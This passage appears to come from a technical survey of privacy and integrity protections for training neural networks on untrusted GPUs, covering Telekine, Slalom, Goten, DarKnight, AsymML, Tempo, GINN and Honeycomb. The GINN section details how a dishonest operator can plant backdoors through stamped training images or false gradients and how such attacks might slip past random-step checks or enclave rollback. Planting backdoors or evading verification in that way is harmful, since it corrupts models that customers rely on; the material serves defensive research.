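An existing design such as Graviton would not have been enough either, because the GPU must also stop reporting when kernels finish and accept launches that do nothing. It must also take commands from its queue at a steady rate, even while a long kernel is running. Otherwise the queue fills up, and the operator can estimate the kernel's running time by watching how often the encrypted contents change. Like Graviton, Telekine turns off unified memory, a feature that moves pages between CPU and GPU on demand and can expose which data a program uses. That precaution looks sensible given *PAGE404* (2026), which describes how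 a spy program could use page migration to estimate how many tokens a language model had processed.

The kernels still take different amounts of time for different data, so Telekine works only if the operator can't measure those times in another way. Hunt and colleagues assume that customers don't leak information to one another through shared GPU hardware, and suggest running one customer at a time as a safe way to ensure this. They exclude leaks through power use, temperature and sound. This is a large exclusion when the attacker is the operator, who supplies the machine's electricity and cooling.

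Hunt and colleagues also conceded a possible leak in the design itself. The copy stream uses small kernels to encrypt and decrypt data. If a training kernel occupies the whole GPU, those kernels may have to wait, and the delayed copy would reveal something about the training kernel's running time to the host. The team saw no such delays in their benchmarks and thought the leak would be hard to exploit. They expected later GPUs to close it by letting urgent kernels interrupt others.

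Telekine leaves some information visible by design. The schedule for training launched 512 kernels in each interval and the schedule for graph algorithms launched 32, so an operator can tell the two kinds of work apart. A customer can choose a more general schedule, but the job runs more slowly. The operator also sees how long the whole job lasts, unless the customer disguises it.

Hunt and colleagues thought total running time revealed little about the data, and their test on ResNet-50 supported this. Asher and colleagues found an exception. Using a service's total response time, its answer and some known details about the patient, they inferred which of ten surgical procedures was in a hidden medical record, with 70% accuracy on the A100. But that attack timed one record at a time. The length of a training run reflects millions of examples, so it is more likely to reveal the scale of the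 project than anything about a particular example.

NVIDIA's H100 later supplied the GPU TEE that Telekine lacked, but it did not hide all of the timing. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that the host could still see some completion signals and that the timing of some transfers could reveal their size.

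## Goten, 2021: training on GPUs that see only masked numbers

*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) needed no special GPU. Like *Slalom*, it treated the GPU as untrusted and sent it only masked numbers. Slalom hid only the inputs to a trained network, while Goten hid both the data and the weights during training.

### How Slalom masks a layer

Most of the work in a neural network is linear. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and for any other input r of the same size, W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. Slalom uses this to hide x:

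1. Before the customer's data arrives, the enclave generates a random mask r and computes Wr.
2. When x arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r).
4. The enclave subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx.

With a weight of 7, an input of 5 and a mask of 20, the GPU receives 25 and returns 175. The enclave subtracts 140 (7 × 20) and gets 35. It then applies the layer's non-linear function, such as ReLU, and starts again with a new mask for the next layer. Masks don't cancel out in non-linear functions, so the enclave must compute these functions itself, but they make up only about 1.5% of the work in the image classifier VGG16.

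The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like the hours on a clock. If the mask r is equally likely to be any number in the range, so is x + r, whatever x is. The GPU therefore gets no information about x, as long as the enclave uses each mask only once. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.

Masking and checking the GPU's answers still left Slalom 4 to 11 times as fast as an enclave working alone.

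### Why this fails for training

Computing Wr takes the enclave as long as computing Wx. Slalom saves time only by computing Wr in advance, and a busy service could use up its stock of prepared masks. During training the weights change after every batch, so a stored Wr is out of date by the next step. If the enclave computed a new Wr each time, it would gain nothing from the GPU. It cannot have the GPU compute Wr either, since anyone who has both r and x + r can work out x.

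Slalom also gives the GPU the weights in plaintext. That is acceptable when the cloud provider owns the model, but a customer who pays to train a new model wants to keep its weights secret.

Rounding is another difficulty. Modular arithmetic needs whole numbers, so Slalom multiplies every value by 2^8 and rounds the result. This works for a finished network because its values stay within a known range. But training produces gradients so small that they would round to zero, and weights can grow until they overflow the format. Slalom's designers, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, listed these difficulties and left training as an open problem.

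### Sharing a secret between servers

Goten precomputes the product of two random matrices. This product doesn't depend on the weights, so it stays valid when they change. The method comes from a 1991 protocol by the cryptographer Donald Beaver and uses secret sharing. To share a secret number a between two servers, a program picks a random number a₀ for one server and gives the other a₁ = a − a₀. Each share alone is random, but the two add up to a.

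Two servers can add shared numbers without revealing them, because each server adds only its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) includes terms such as a₀b₁, and neither server holds both factors. A Beaver triplet, which consists of two random numbers, u and v, and their product z, solves this problem.

Goten uses three servers, each with a GPU, and assumes non-collusion, meaning that their operators do not pool what they see. Two of the servers also have an SGX enclave. The owners of the training data check both enclaves by attestation and send the data to either one. The enclaves then share the data and a set of random seeds, and run the same training program on the same batches. Both enclaves hold the real weights, data and intermediate values. The shared seeds let them generate identical masks without sending them to each other.

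Suppose training has to multiply two matrices a and b, such as a layer's weights and its input. GPU 0 and GPU 1 are in the servers with enclaves, and GPU 2 is in the remaining server.

1. GPU 2 generates u and v from random seeds, computes z = uv and sends z to both enclaves.
2. Each enclave generates the same u and v and computes the masked values e = a − u and f = b − v. It also splits a and b into shares.
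3. GPU 0 receives a₀, b₀, e and f, and returns c₀ = a₀f + eb₀.
4. GPU 1 receives a₁, b₁, e and f, and returns c₁ = a₁f + eb₁ − ef.
5. Each enclave adds z + c₀ + c₁, which equals ab.

Adding the shares in the last step gives c₀ + c₁ = af + eb − ef. Substituting e = a − u and f = b − v turns this into ab − uv, and adding z = uv gives ab.

For example, let a = 5 and b = 7, with masks u = 20 and v = 30. Then e = a − u = −15 and f = b − v = −23. If the first shares of a and b are 11 and 40, the second shares are −6 and −33.

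| | Numbers it holds | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 2 | 20, 30 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| GPU 0 | 11, 40, −15, −23 | 11 × (−23) + (−15) × 40 = −853 |
| GPU 1 | −6, −33, −15, −23 | (−6) × (−23) + (−15) × (−33) − (−15) × (−23) = 288 |

The three results sum to 35, which is 5 × 7. In the real system the numbers also wrap around, so each value a GPU receives is equally likely to be any number in the range.

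The backward pass needs two more products for each layer. One multiplies the gradient by the layer's input, to find how to change the weights, and the other multiplies the gradient by the weights, to pass the error back to the previous layer. Both use the same protocol. The enclaves compute everything else, including the weight updates.

In Beaver's original protocol, the servers had to exchange messages to find e and f. Goten's enclaves already know a and b, so they compute e and f on their own. Ng and colleagues report that this cuts communication by roughly 75%.

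### Fitting the numbers into 53 bits

Fast matrix libraries for GPUs do not support modular arithmetic on integers. Like Slalom, Goten therefore stores its integers as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 53 significant bits. This limits the numbers in two ways. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of k smaller products, and masked values can be as large as the modulus q, so q²k must stay below 2^53. The true answer must also be smaller than q, or it would wrap around and the enclaves would recover the wrong number. If the real values are no larger than p, this requires p²k < q. Together the two conditions give

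p⁴k³ < 2^53.

With a single product, p can have about 13 bits. With sums of 1,000 products, p has to be below 55.

Goten must round its values to very small integers without losing the information that training needs, so it uses SWALP, a method that picks a new scale for every matrix at every step. The enclave finds the largest absolute value in the matrix and multiplies the whole matrix by a power of two that brings this value to between 64 and 128. It then rounds each entry up or down at random. If the largest weight is 0.3, the enclave multiplies by 2^8 and gets about 77. If the largest gradient is 0.0003, it multiplies by 2^18 and gets about 79. Slalom's fixed scale would have rounded that gradient to zero. When the product comes back, the enclave reverses the scaling. It also stores the weights at full precision so that small updates are not lost.

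Even these values break the strict limit. With p = 128, the formula allows sums of only about 320 products, but Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11, whose widest layers add up 4,608. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every value is as large as possible and no positive and negative terms cancel. Goten appears to depend on real sums being much smaller than that. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary data, but the protocol would not detect a sum that wrapped around.

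### Speed and accuracy

Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on the small images of CIFAR-10. For comparison, they built CaffeScone, which runs the machine-learning library Caffe inside an SGX enclave without a GPU. They also compared Goten with published figures for Falcon, which trains on three non-colluding servers using cryptography alone.

| | Network | Images per hour | Images per second |
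|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | VGG-16 | 1,482 | 0.4 |
| CaffeScone | VGG-11 | 28,800 | 8 |
| Goten | VGG-11 | 196,733 | 55 |

Goten was 132.64 times as fast as Falcon, but Falcon trained a larger network that needs up to twice as much computation per image. Adjusted for that difference, Goten was still at least 66 times as fast.

Goten was 6.84 times as fast as CaffeScone, but not all of the speed-up came from the GPUs. Goten's non-linear layers, which never leave the enclave, ran 8 times as fast as CaffeScone's because Goten managed the enclave's small memory better. If CaffeScone had handled those layers equally well, Goten would have been about 4.3 times as fast overall. The non-linear layers also limit further gains. They took 3.4 seconds per batch of 512 images, so even infinitely fast GPUs would have raised Goten's speed to only about 150 images per second.

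Ng and colleagues did not time an unprotected GPU. The nearest measurement comes from *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021), which also sends masked work from an enclave to GPUs. In its tests, three unprotected GPUs trained VGG16 on ImageNet 273 times as fast as an SGX enclave did. At that ratio, unprotected GPUs would process about 2,200 images per second to CaffeScone's 8, or 40 times as many as Goten. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams used different data, hardware and enclave software. Still, Goten clearly recovered only a small part of the speed lost by moving training from unprotected GPUs into an enclave.

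Goten's rounding also reduced accuracy somewhat. The network reached 89% within 40 hours but had not reached 90% after 200 passes through the data, while CaffeScone did reach 90%. Goten's speed advantage over CaffeScone shrank as the accuracy target rose, from 10.8 times as fast at 85% to 4.9 times as fast at 89%. On a set of breast tissue images, which is closer to the kind of data that needs protecting, Goten reached 86% accuracy in 47 minutes.

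All these times combine measurements from two setups. Ng and colleagues measured GPU work and network traffic on three Google Cloud machines that had NVIDIA V100 GPUs but could only simulate SGX, without its protection. They measured the enclave's work on a desktop computer with real SGX. For the accuracy results, they trained on a GPU and rescaled the time axis to match. So they never ran the complete, protected system from start to finish.

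Goten's speed also depends on the connection between the servers. Ng and colleagues calculate that it needs at least 100 megabits per second to beat CaffeScone, and that the speedup levels off at about 8 times near 10 gigabits per second. Customers can do without GPU 2's server if the two enclaves prepare the triplets themselves in advance, but this doubles the total running time.

### What the customer still has to trust

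Both enclaves hold the complete weights and training data, so a flaw in SGX that let an attacker into either one would defeat the masking entirely.

Non-collusion is an even bigger assumption, because any two of the three operators can undo the masks together. The operators of GPU 0 and GPU 1 can add their two shares of a to recover it. GPU 2 holds u and the other two GPUs both hold a − u, so the operator of GPU 2 can recover a with help from either of the others. Messages between servers also have to be encrypted, since an operator who saw z, c₀ and c₁ could add them up as the enclaves do.

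Ng and colleagues suggest that competing cloud providers, some of the organisations that contribute data, or public bodies such as hospitals could run the three servers. This arrangement could suit hospitals that train a model together. A customer who rents all three servers from one cloud provider is not protected against that provider.

The servers must also follow the protocol. Ng and colleagues argue that the TEE can ensure the integrity of the code, but this covers only the enclaves, not the GPUs or the software that drives them. If GPU 1 returned 289 instead of 288 in the example above, the enclaves would calculate 36, and Goten has no step that would catch the error. Goten therefore provides confidentiality but not integrity, since a dishonest operator could add any error to a layer's output or to a gradient without seeing the number it was changing. The enclaves hold a, b and the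 claimed product, so they could apply Freivalds' check, the quick random test that Slalom uses on its GPU's results.

Ng and colleagues also warn against using their published code to protect real data. The code is a prototype for measuring speed and leaves out attestation and the secure channel to the customer.

### DarKnight, AsymML and Tempo

Unlike Goten, DarKnight lets the GPUs see the weights. An enclave mixes several training images and a random mask in secret proportions, and sends each GPU one of the mixtures. In a minimal case with an input of 5, a mask of 20 and a weight of 7, one GPU might receive 5 + 20 = 25 and another 2 × 5 + 20 = 30. They return 175 and 210, and the enclave subtracts one from the other to get 5 × 7 = 35. The GPUs thus multiply the mask by the weights, which Slalom's enclave had to do in advance, and for K images this takes only one extra mixture. One more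 mixture gives the enclave a second way to calculate each result, so it can detect a GPU that returns wrong answers. Extra masks and GPUs protect the images when some of the GPUs collude, but not when all of them do. The GPUs also receive the weight updates, which can reveal training images. Hashemi and colleagues reduce this risk by adding up the updates from many images before releasing them.

AsymML needs only one GPU and does not assume that servers won't collude. Niu, Ali and Avestimehr (2021), who present it in *3LegRace*, point out that Goten and DarKnight fail if the servers collude. The channels of an image, and of the intermediate values computed from it, are strongly correlated, so a few basic patterns capture most of the information. AsymML's enclave does the arithmetic on those patterns, adds a little random noise to what remains, and sends that to the GPU. Because the remainder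 is so small, it needs only about a twentieth of the noise that the full image would need for the same formal privacy guarantee. Accuracy stayed almost the same as without protection.

The guarantee is weaker than a one-time pad's, because the GPU can still learn a limited amount. It also weakens with each pass through the data, because the GPU receives a new noisy remainder of each image and the formula for the noise does not account for the number of passes. When Niu and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the remainders, the trained network recognised the results about 11% of the time, close to chance for ten classes. This is reassuring about the attacks they tried but is weak evidence that better ones would fail. Like DarKnight, AsymML leaves the weights visible.

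*Tempo* (Xu and Fang, 2024) hides the weights without assuming non-collusion. The enclave shuffles the rows and columns of both matrices and multiplies them by secret numbers that it can later cancel out. To compute 5 × 7, for example, it might multiply 5 by 6, divide by 2 and send 15, then multiply 7 by 2 and send 14. The GPU returns 210, and the enclave divides by 6 to get 35. The enclave then runs Freivalds' check on the result. It can use one set of secret numbers for all of a layer's batches in a full pass through the data, and it reuses scrambled matrices from the forward pass in the backward pass, which halves the number of encryption operations.

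Tempo gains speed by scrambling many matrices in the same way before the GPU receives them, but this makes it less secure than a one-time pad, which is safe because it is never used twice. The scrambling also multiplies values, which leaves zeros as zeros, so the GPU can count the zeros that ReLU produces. *TEESlice* (2024), on protecting models with TEEs, warns that attackers may be able to crack schemes that only shuffle or scale the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke one lightweight scheme for hiding weights, ArrowCloak, although that scheme differs from Tempo's.

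| | Goten | DarKnight | AsymML | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden from the GPU | Yes | No | No | Yes, by scrambling |
| Protection depends on GPUs not colluding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Catches wrong GPU results | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speed-up over an enclave alone | 6.8 times | 6.5 times on average | Up to 7.6 times | 4.4 times, or 4 over a network |

The speed-ups were measured on different networks and machines and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Every system with a known figure was much slower than unprotected GPUs. AsymML was about 15 times slower, and DarKnight was 24 to 41 times slower.

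### Language models

No published system appears to have trained a whole language model on GPUs that receive only masked data. The closest attempt, described in *A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework For Large Language Model* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned an existing model, adapting it to a new task. The model was ChatGLM-6B, which has six billion weights, and the training data was five sets of medical text. The system used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with about 15 million parameters. The added matrices stayed in an SGX enclave, and the GPU ran the frozen layers on masked inputs. Freezing the weights avoids Slalom's main problem, because the product of the weights and a mask stays valid when the weights don't change.

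Goten was still very slow. Each training example took 17.06 seconds, compared with 0.48 seconds on an unprotected GPU and 17.92 seconds when the whole model ran inside a TEE on a CPU, so using the GPU saved only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the time spent masking data and moving it between the enclave and the GPU. Language models also use attention, which multiplies two matrices that both depend on the secret text, and the formula for unmasking the result contains three more matrix products.

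Their masks are also weaker than Goten's, because they added them to 16-bit floating-point numbers and, as Ng and colleagues stress, masked values are uniformly random only in modular arithmetic. A faster version of the system, at 4.33 seconds per example, avoids masked GPU work altogether by training the last few layers inside a large CPU TEE.

Most later work on masking for language models concerns inference, where the weights are fixed. Nayan and Zhang (2025), in *SecureInfer*, split LLaMA-2 between an SGX enclave and an untrusted GPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that a GPU generates text 10 to 27 times as fast as a CPU with Intel TDX, so there is still a strong reason to move work out of the TEE. Fixed weights make it attractive to prepare masks in advance, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes weaknesses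 in systems that do so. For training, *TENNOR* (2026) runs wide networks entirely inside CPU TEEs and hides which parts of memory the program accesses.

Goten's number format would also constrain language models, which often multiply matrices 4,096 entries wide. For sums of that length, the strict limit restricts every value to less than about 19. Larger values are possible if typical sums stay small, as they seem to in VGG-11, but nobody has shown that they stay small in a language model over a full training run.

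## GINN, 2020 to 2022: checking a random sample of training steps

Goten hid the weights and the training data but could not detect incorrect results from a GPU. *GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), first published in 2020 as *GOAT*, describes a system that provides only integrity. The GPU holds the data and the weights in plaintext, and an SGX enclave checks that the GPU trains the network as the customer asked. This suits a network that learns to recognise traffic signs from public photographs, because tampering with the network could cause a crash.

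The main threat is a backdoor. An attacker stamps a pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels, for example from "dog" to "cat". The finished network then gives the attacker's answer whenever the pattern appears. It is as accurate as a clean network on ordinary images, so testing it on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Retraining doesn't always remove a backdoor, even if the owner has examples of the pattern. Tools that search finished networks for backdoors existed, but one of them, Neural Cleanse, needs many clean images and finds only fairly small patterns. GINN therefore protects the training process.

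Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system, the GPU and all memory outside the enclave, and who knows the network, the learning algorithm and the data. They also assume that the CPU chip is sound and that the attacker does not stop the job.

The GINN paper calls GINN the first system to protect training by checking random steps inside a TEE, but TrustFL also dates from 2020. Zhang, Li and colleagues described TrustFL in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*. They designed it for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own machines and share the updates. The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) lists TrustFL as an SGX system that checks a sample of the work done on a GPU.

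### From the data set to a signed model

A training run in GINN goes as follows:

1. After attestation, the customer sends the enclave a key. The enclave decrypts the data set, checks that nobody has altered it, and gives the GPU the plaintext and a set of random starting weights.
2. At the start of each step, the enclave sends the GPU random seeds. One seed determines which examples go into the batch. Others fix the random choices inside the layers, such as dropout, which switches off some neurons during training.
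3. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradients.
4. The enclave clips the gradients, which means forcing them into a narrow range. It then updates the weights and saves an authenticated snapshot of them outside the enclave.
5. The enclave decides at random whether to check the step. If so, it adds the check to a queue and lets the GPU carry on.
6. For each check in the queue, the enclave loads the snapshot from just before the step, regenerates the seeds, recomputes the gradients and compares them with the GPU's.
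7. If every check succeeds, the enclave signs a hash that covers the final weights, the model's version number, the data set and the customer's public key.

The seeds let the enclave repeat a training step exactly, and they stop the operator from picking convenient batches and claiming they were random. The order of steps 3 and 5 matters because an operator that knew in advance which training steps the enclave would check could cheat on the others. The operator may notice that the enclave is checking an earlier training step, but each decision is independent, so this doesn't help it predict the next one.

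### Freivalds' check

Recomputing a step inside the enclave takes as long as training there. To save time, GINN can verify the GPU's matrix products instead of repeating them. Like Slalom, it uses a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The GPU says that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The enclave picks a random vector s, say (2, 3), and computes:

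1. Bs = (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 7 × 2 + 8 × 3) = (28, 38)
2. A(Bs) = (1 × 28 + 2 × 38, 3 × 28 + 4 × 38) = (104, 236)
3. Cs = (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 51 × 3) = (104, 239)

If C were the true product, the last two results would be equal. They differ, so the enclave rejects C.

The check would have missed this error only if the second entry of s had been zero. With s = (2, 0), for example, the zero cancels the column that contains the mistake, and both sides come to (38, 86). If the enclave draws each entry of s from a million values, the chance of this is one in a million. The same reasoning covers any wrong product. If an entry of C is wrong and every entry of s is fixed except the one that multiplies it, at most one value of that remaining entry can make the two sides agree. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values to draw from, and k independent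 repetitions reduce this bound to 1/|S|^k. A correct product always passes.

The GPU must not have access to s until it has returned its answer. If it had s = (2, 3) beforehand, it could add (3, −2) to any row of C, and the check would miss the error because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which uses the same check in a cryptographic protocol, therefore fixes the GPU's answer before drawing s.

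For n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. At n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of 1 billion.

The speedup is much smaller in training. In GINN's ImageNet tests, the check made the enclave about 2.2 times as fast on VGG networks, but only about 1.2 times as fast on ResNets. The enclave still has to compute everything that isn't a matrix product and move large matrices through a small memory. *Slalom* could also prepare part of the check in advance because its weights were fixed. On CIFAR10, which has small images, the check roughly doubled the speed of the backward pass for one VGG-11 network, from 17 to 35 images per second, but slowed the forward pass from 60 to 46.

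Freivalds' proof also requires exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally train with rounded numbers. A GPU and a CPU can round differently even when neither has been tampered with, a problem that later recomputation schemes had to solve.

### How many steps to check

Suppose the operator corrupts m steps and the enclave checks each step with probability p. A single corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − p. The checks are independent, so all m steps escape with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that the enclave catches at least one is

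1 − (1 − p)^m.

If the operator corrupts 70 steps and the enclave checks a random tenth of all steps, the enclave misses the attack with probability 0.9^70, or about 0.0006. It catches a single corrupted step 10% of the time.

By the same formula, the enclave needs a checking rate of p = 1 − 0.001^(1/m) to detect an attack with probability 99.9%, which is close to 6.9/m when m is large. If an attack takes twice as many steps, the enclave can check about half as often.

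Asvadishirehjini and colleagues write the formula in terms of the fraction of steps that the attacker corrupts. This gives nearly the same answer, but it can hide that detection at a given checking rate depends on the number of corrupted steps. *GOAT* gives the example of five corrupted steps in 100,000 and says that checking about 10% of steps catches the attack with 99.9% probability. In a run of exactly 100,000 steps, the probability would be only 41%. The 2022 paper changed the example to 70 corrupted steps in a million, for which the claim is right.

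Freivalds' check has a small chance of missing a corrupted step even when the enclave examines it. The paper gives this chance as 1/|S|^(nk), where n is the number of matrix products in a step. The correct bound is 1/|S|^k, because an attacker who falsifies one product has to get past only that product's checks. The mistake makes little difference in practice. When |S| is large, a corrupted step is far more likely to escape detection because the enclave didn't check it than because the check missed it.

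### Limiting what one step can do

Without gradient clipping, an attacker can set the weights to any chosen values in one step. Each training step replaces the weights W with W − αG, where G is the gradient and α is the learning rate. An attacker who wants the weights W* can return the false gradient G = (W − W*)/α. For example, if a weight is 0.3, the attacker wants 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the GPU returns −5 and the update produces 0.8. The attacker can do this for every weight at once in the last step of training, and an enclave that checks a random 10% of steps will miss it nine times out of ten.

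Sampling works as a defence only because clipping spreads the attack over many steps. When the enclave clips a gradient, it caps the size of each number in it. If the cap is 0.0005, the weight in the example can move by at most 0.00005 per step, so changing it from 0.3 to 0.8 takes at least 10,000 steps. An enclave that checked only one step in a thousand would almost certainly catch at least one of them.

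But an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by making small changes to many of a network's millions of weights, without moving any single weight that far. The clipping limit therefore doesn't give a useful minimum number of steps, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues had to measure how many a backdoor takes.

### Backdoors in small image classifiers

The first experiments used three collections of small images: MNIST, CIFAR10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. The simulated attacker trains honestly up to a chosen point, then adds stamped images to each batch and labels them all as one target class. Once the backdoor works well enough, the attacker returns to honest training. If the backdoor fades too much, the attacker starts again.

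The team tried six patterns, several starting times and several proportions of stamped images. Of more than 600 networks, 267 had both a working backdoor and good accuracy on clean images. For these, the team calculated the checking rate needed to detect the attack with 99.9% probability.

- A large, multicoloured patch worked best. Photo filters that change the whole image, similar to those on Instagram, took many more steps, because the network had to give different answers to pictures that differed only in tone.
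- Timing mattered. If the attack came too early, later honest training erased it. If it came too late, the learning rate had already dropped and each step changed too little. The best time was in between, except on MNIST, where networks learn quickly and an early backdoor lasted.
- Batches in which more than half the images carried the pattern usually worked best, although a share above 90% could harm the training.
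- Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed, so the team left them out of the results.

For MNIST and GTSRB, the enclave needed to check only a few per cent of steps. The rates for CIFAR10 were higher, and their plot extends to 20%. By the formula, a 20% rate corresponds to an attack of only about 31 steps.

The MNIST and GTSRB results are weaker evidence about clipping than they appear, because those networks used the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size before it updates the weights, so shrinking all the gradients hardly changes the update. In these runs the low learning rate, 0.0001 or less, probably slowed the attacker more than clipping did.

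### Backdoors on ImageNet

The larger test used ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. The team retrained the last five layers, which hold about 10 million of the network's 21 million weights, for 30 passes through the data. Starting in the third pass, the attacker put the multicoloured patch on half the images in each batch. The goal was to make the network assign patched images from 10 or 50 of the 1,000 classes to a single target class.

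| Classes attacked | Clipping limit | Accuracy on clean images | Success of the backdoor | Attack steps | Checking rate for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 71% | 100% | 280 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 2 | 71% | 100% | 280 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 57% | 99% | 2,540 | 0.0027 |
| 50 | 5 | 71% | 93% | 181 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 2 | 71% | 93% | 181 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 57% | 92% | 1,380 | 0.005 |

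The clipping limits of 5 and 2 gave identical results, which suggests that they rarely clipped anything. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues say these limits force the attacker to continue for longer, but they had no successful unclipped run for comparison, because training without clipping was unstable and reached only 1% accuracy.

The limit of 0.0005 did slow the attacker. The attack on 10 classes took nine times as many steps, and the attack on 50 classes took nearly eight times as many. But without any attack, the network reached about 61% accuracy with this limit and about 72% with the looser ones, so a customer would have to give up about 11 percentage points to get the protection the argument depends on.

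A better learning rate might reduce the accuracy lost to clipping. The team trained 30 ResNet56 networks on CIFAR10 without an attack. When the learning rate started at 0.1, networks with clipping limits of 0.001 and 0.0005 were nearly as accurate as unclipped ones. The team did not show the same for ImageNet.

### Whether the enclave can keep up

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured speed on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 GPU. The GPU trained ResNet34 on about 60 images per second and the enclave trained it on about 1.5, so the GPU was about 40 times as fast. The Slalom paper had reported a gap of 50 times or more for predictions. Freivalds' check raised the enclave's speed to 1.79 images per second.

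At a checking rate of p, the enclave must process 60p images per second to keep pace with the GPU. It can process at most 1.79, so p can be no higher than about 0.03. At that rate, an attack must last at least 227 steps for the enclave to detect it with 99.9% probability. The 280-step attack on ImageNet is long enough, but detecting the 181-step attack with the same probability requires a rate of 0.038, which would slow the GPU to about 47 images per second.

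Since checks wait in a queue, the GPU could also keep training while the enclave falls behind. But at a checking rate of 0.1, one day of GPU training would leave the enclave with more than three days of checking, all of which would have to finish before the customer got a signature.

The GINN paper reports training 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside an enclave. The upper end is calculated, and no one timed a full run at that speed. Freivalds' check makes the enclave about 2.2 times as fast on VGG networks, and checking only a tenth of the steps multiplies that by ten, to 22. For ResNet34, the same calculation gives a factor of about 12.5, or 18 images per second, which is less than a third of the GPU's speed on its own. If the enclave checked 3% of the steps or fewer, the GPU's speed would be the limit, and the factor could reach about 40.

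These figures cover only the forward and backward passes. The enclave also has to receive, clip and apply the gradients at every step, including the steps it doesn't check. ResNet34's gradients take up about 84 MB, nearly all the memory an early SGX enclave could use. VGG16 has about 550 MB of weights.

The gap is smaller on newer hardware. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) used similar random checks while fine-tuning small language models, with an AMD confidential virtual machine as the checker. Training entirely inside that machine took 8 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, so by the same arithmetic the checker should keep pace when checking up to about 11% of steps. The measurements are consistent with this estimate. Checking 10% of the steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the running time, while checking 15% added up to 30%.

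### Where the argument could fail

The detection formula holds for any attack, but its result depends on m, and the team took its values of m only from the attacks it tried. If the enclave checks steps at a rate that detects an attack of a certain length with 99.9% probability, it will detect an attack half as long with 97% probability and one a tenth as long with only 50%.

An attack could plausibly take fewer steps than those GINN simulated. GINN's simulated attacker computed genuine gradients from stamped images, but a real one controls the GPU and can return any numbers within the clipping limit. It could train a backdoored network separately, then choose each false gradient to move the customer's weights as far as possible towards that network. Ge and colleagues used this kind of steering to recover the accuracy that a network loses when training adds noise to protect privacy. With 120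 false steps, a CIFAR10 network went from 72% to 85% accuracy at the weakest privacy setting, but gained almost nothing at the two stricter ones. Planting a backdoor is a different task, so this doesn't show that GINN would fail. But if 120 steps were enough, an enclave that checked 0.27% of steps, the rate that GINN's longest ImageNet attack suggests, would detect the attack only 28% of the time.

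With clipping, the customer can improve the odds of catching an attack by tightening the limit or checking a larger share of steps, but would still have to choose both settings without knowing the best attack.

The operator must also be unable to rewind the enclave to an earlier state. Otherwise, the operator could corrupt a step, see whether the enclave catches it, and rewind and try again if it does. In the 181-step attack, the enclave would catch about seven steps on average, so the operator would need only about seven rewinds. GINN does not prevent this itself, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues refer readers to ROTE, a separate system that protects enclaves against rollback.

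Finally, GINN assumes that the customer's data are clean. The enclave confirms that the GPU trains on the data set the customer sent, but it doesn't check for stamped images. If a contributor to the data set added some, an honest GPU would compute the correct gradients from them, every check would pass, and the enclave would sign a network with a backdoor. The signed hash covers the data set, so an investigator could later prove which data produced the network if somebody had kept a copy.

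## Honeycomb, 2023: checking GPU programs before they run

GINN could catch a GPU that returned false gradients, but it let the operator read the weights and training data. Graviton would have kept the operator out of GPU memory, but it required a redesigned chip. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed *Honeycomb*, a GPU TEE for a card that AMD already sold, the Radeon RX6900XT, with no hardware changes. Their software runs on the CPU in AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. It analyses each kernel's machine code at load time and rejects the kernel unless it can show that the kernel stays within its own part of GPU memory.

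Honeycomb assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, hypervisor, driver and compiler, can tap PCIe, and can launch applications on the same GPU as the victim. Applications that don't trust one another can still share the GPU if every kernel on it provably stays within its own memory.

### What the validator checks

A program called the validator analyzes the machine code directly, so nobody has to trust the compiler to produce a safe kernel. It checks that the kernel never reads a register that it hasn't set, since the register might still hold another program's data, and that every jump lands on a valid instruction. Most of the work is bounding the addresses that the kernel reads and writes.

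Honeycomb divides each application's GPU address space into four regions:

- The private region holds the application's data. Its kernels can read and write there freely.
- The read-only region holds the kernels' code and arguments, so a kernel cannot rewrite itself after passing the check.
- The read-write region holds values that a kernel moves out of registers when it runs short of them.
- The protected region is for Honeycomb's own use, and the application's kernels cannot touch it.

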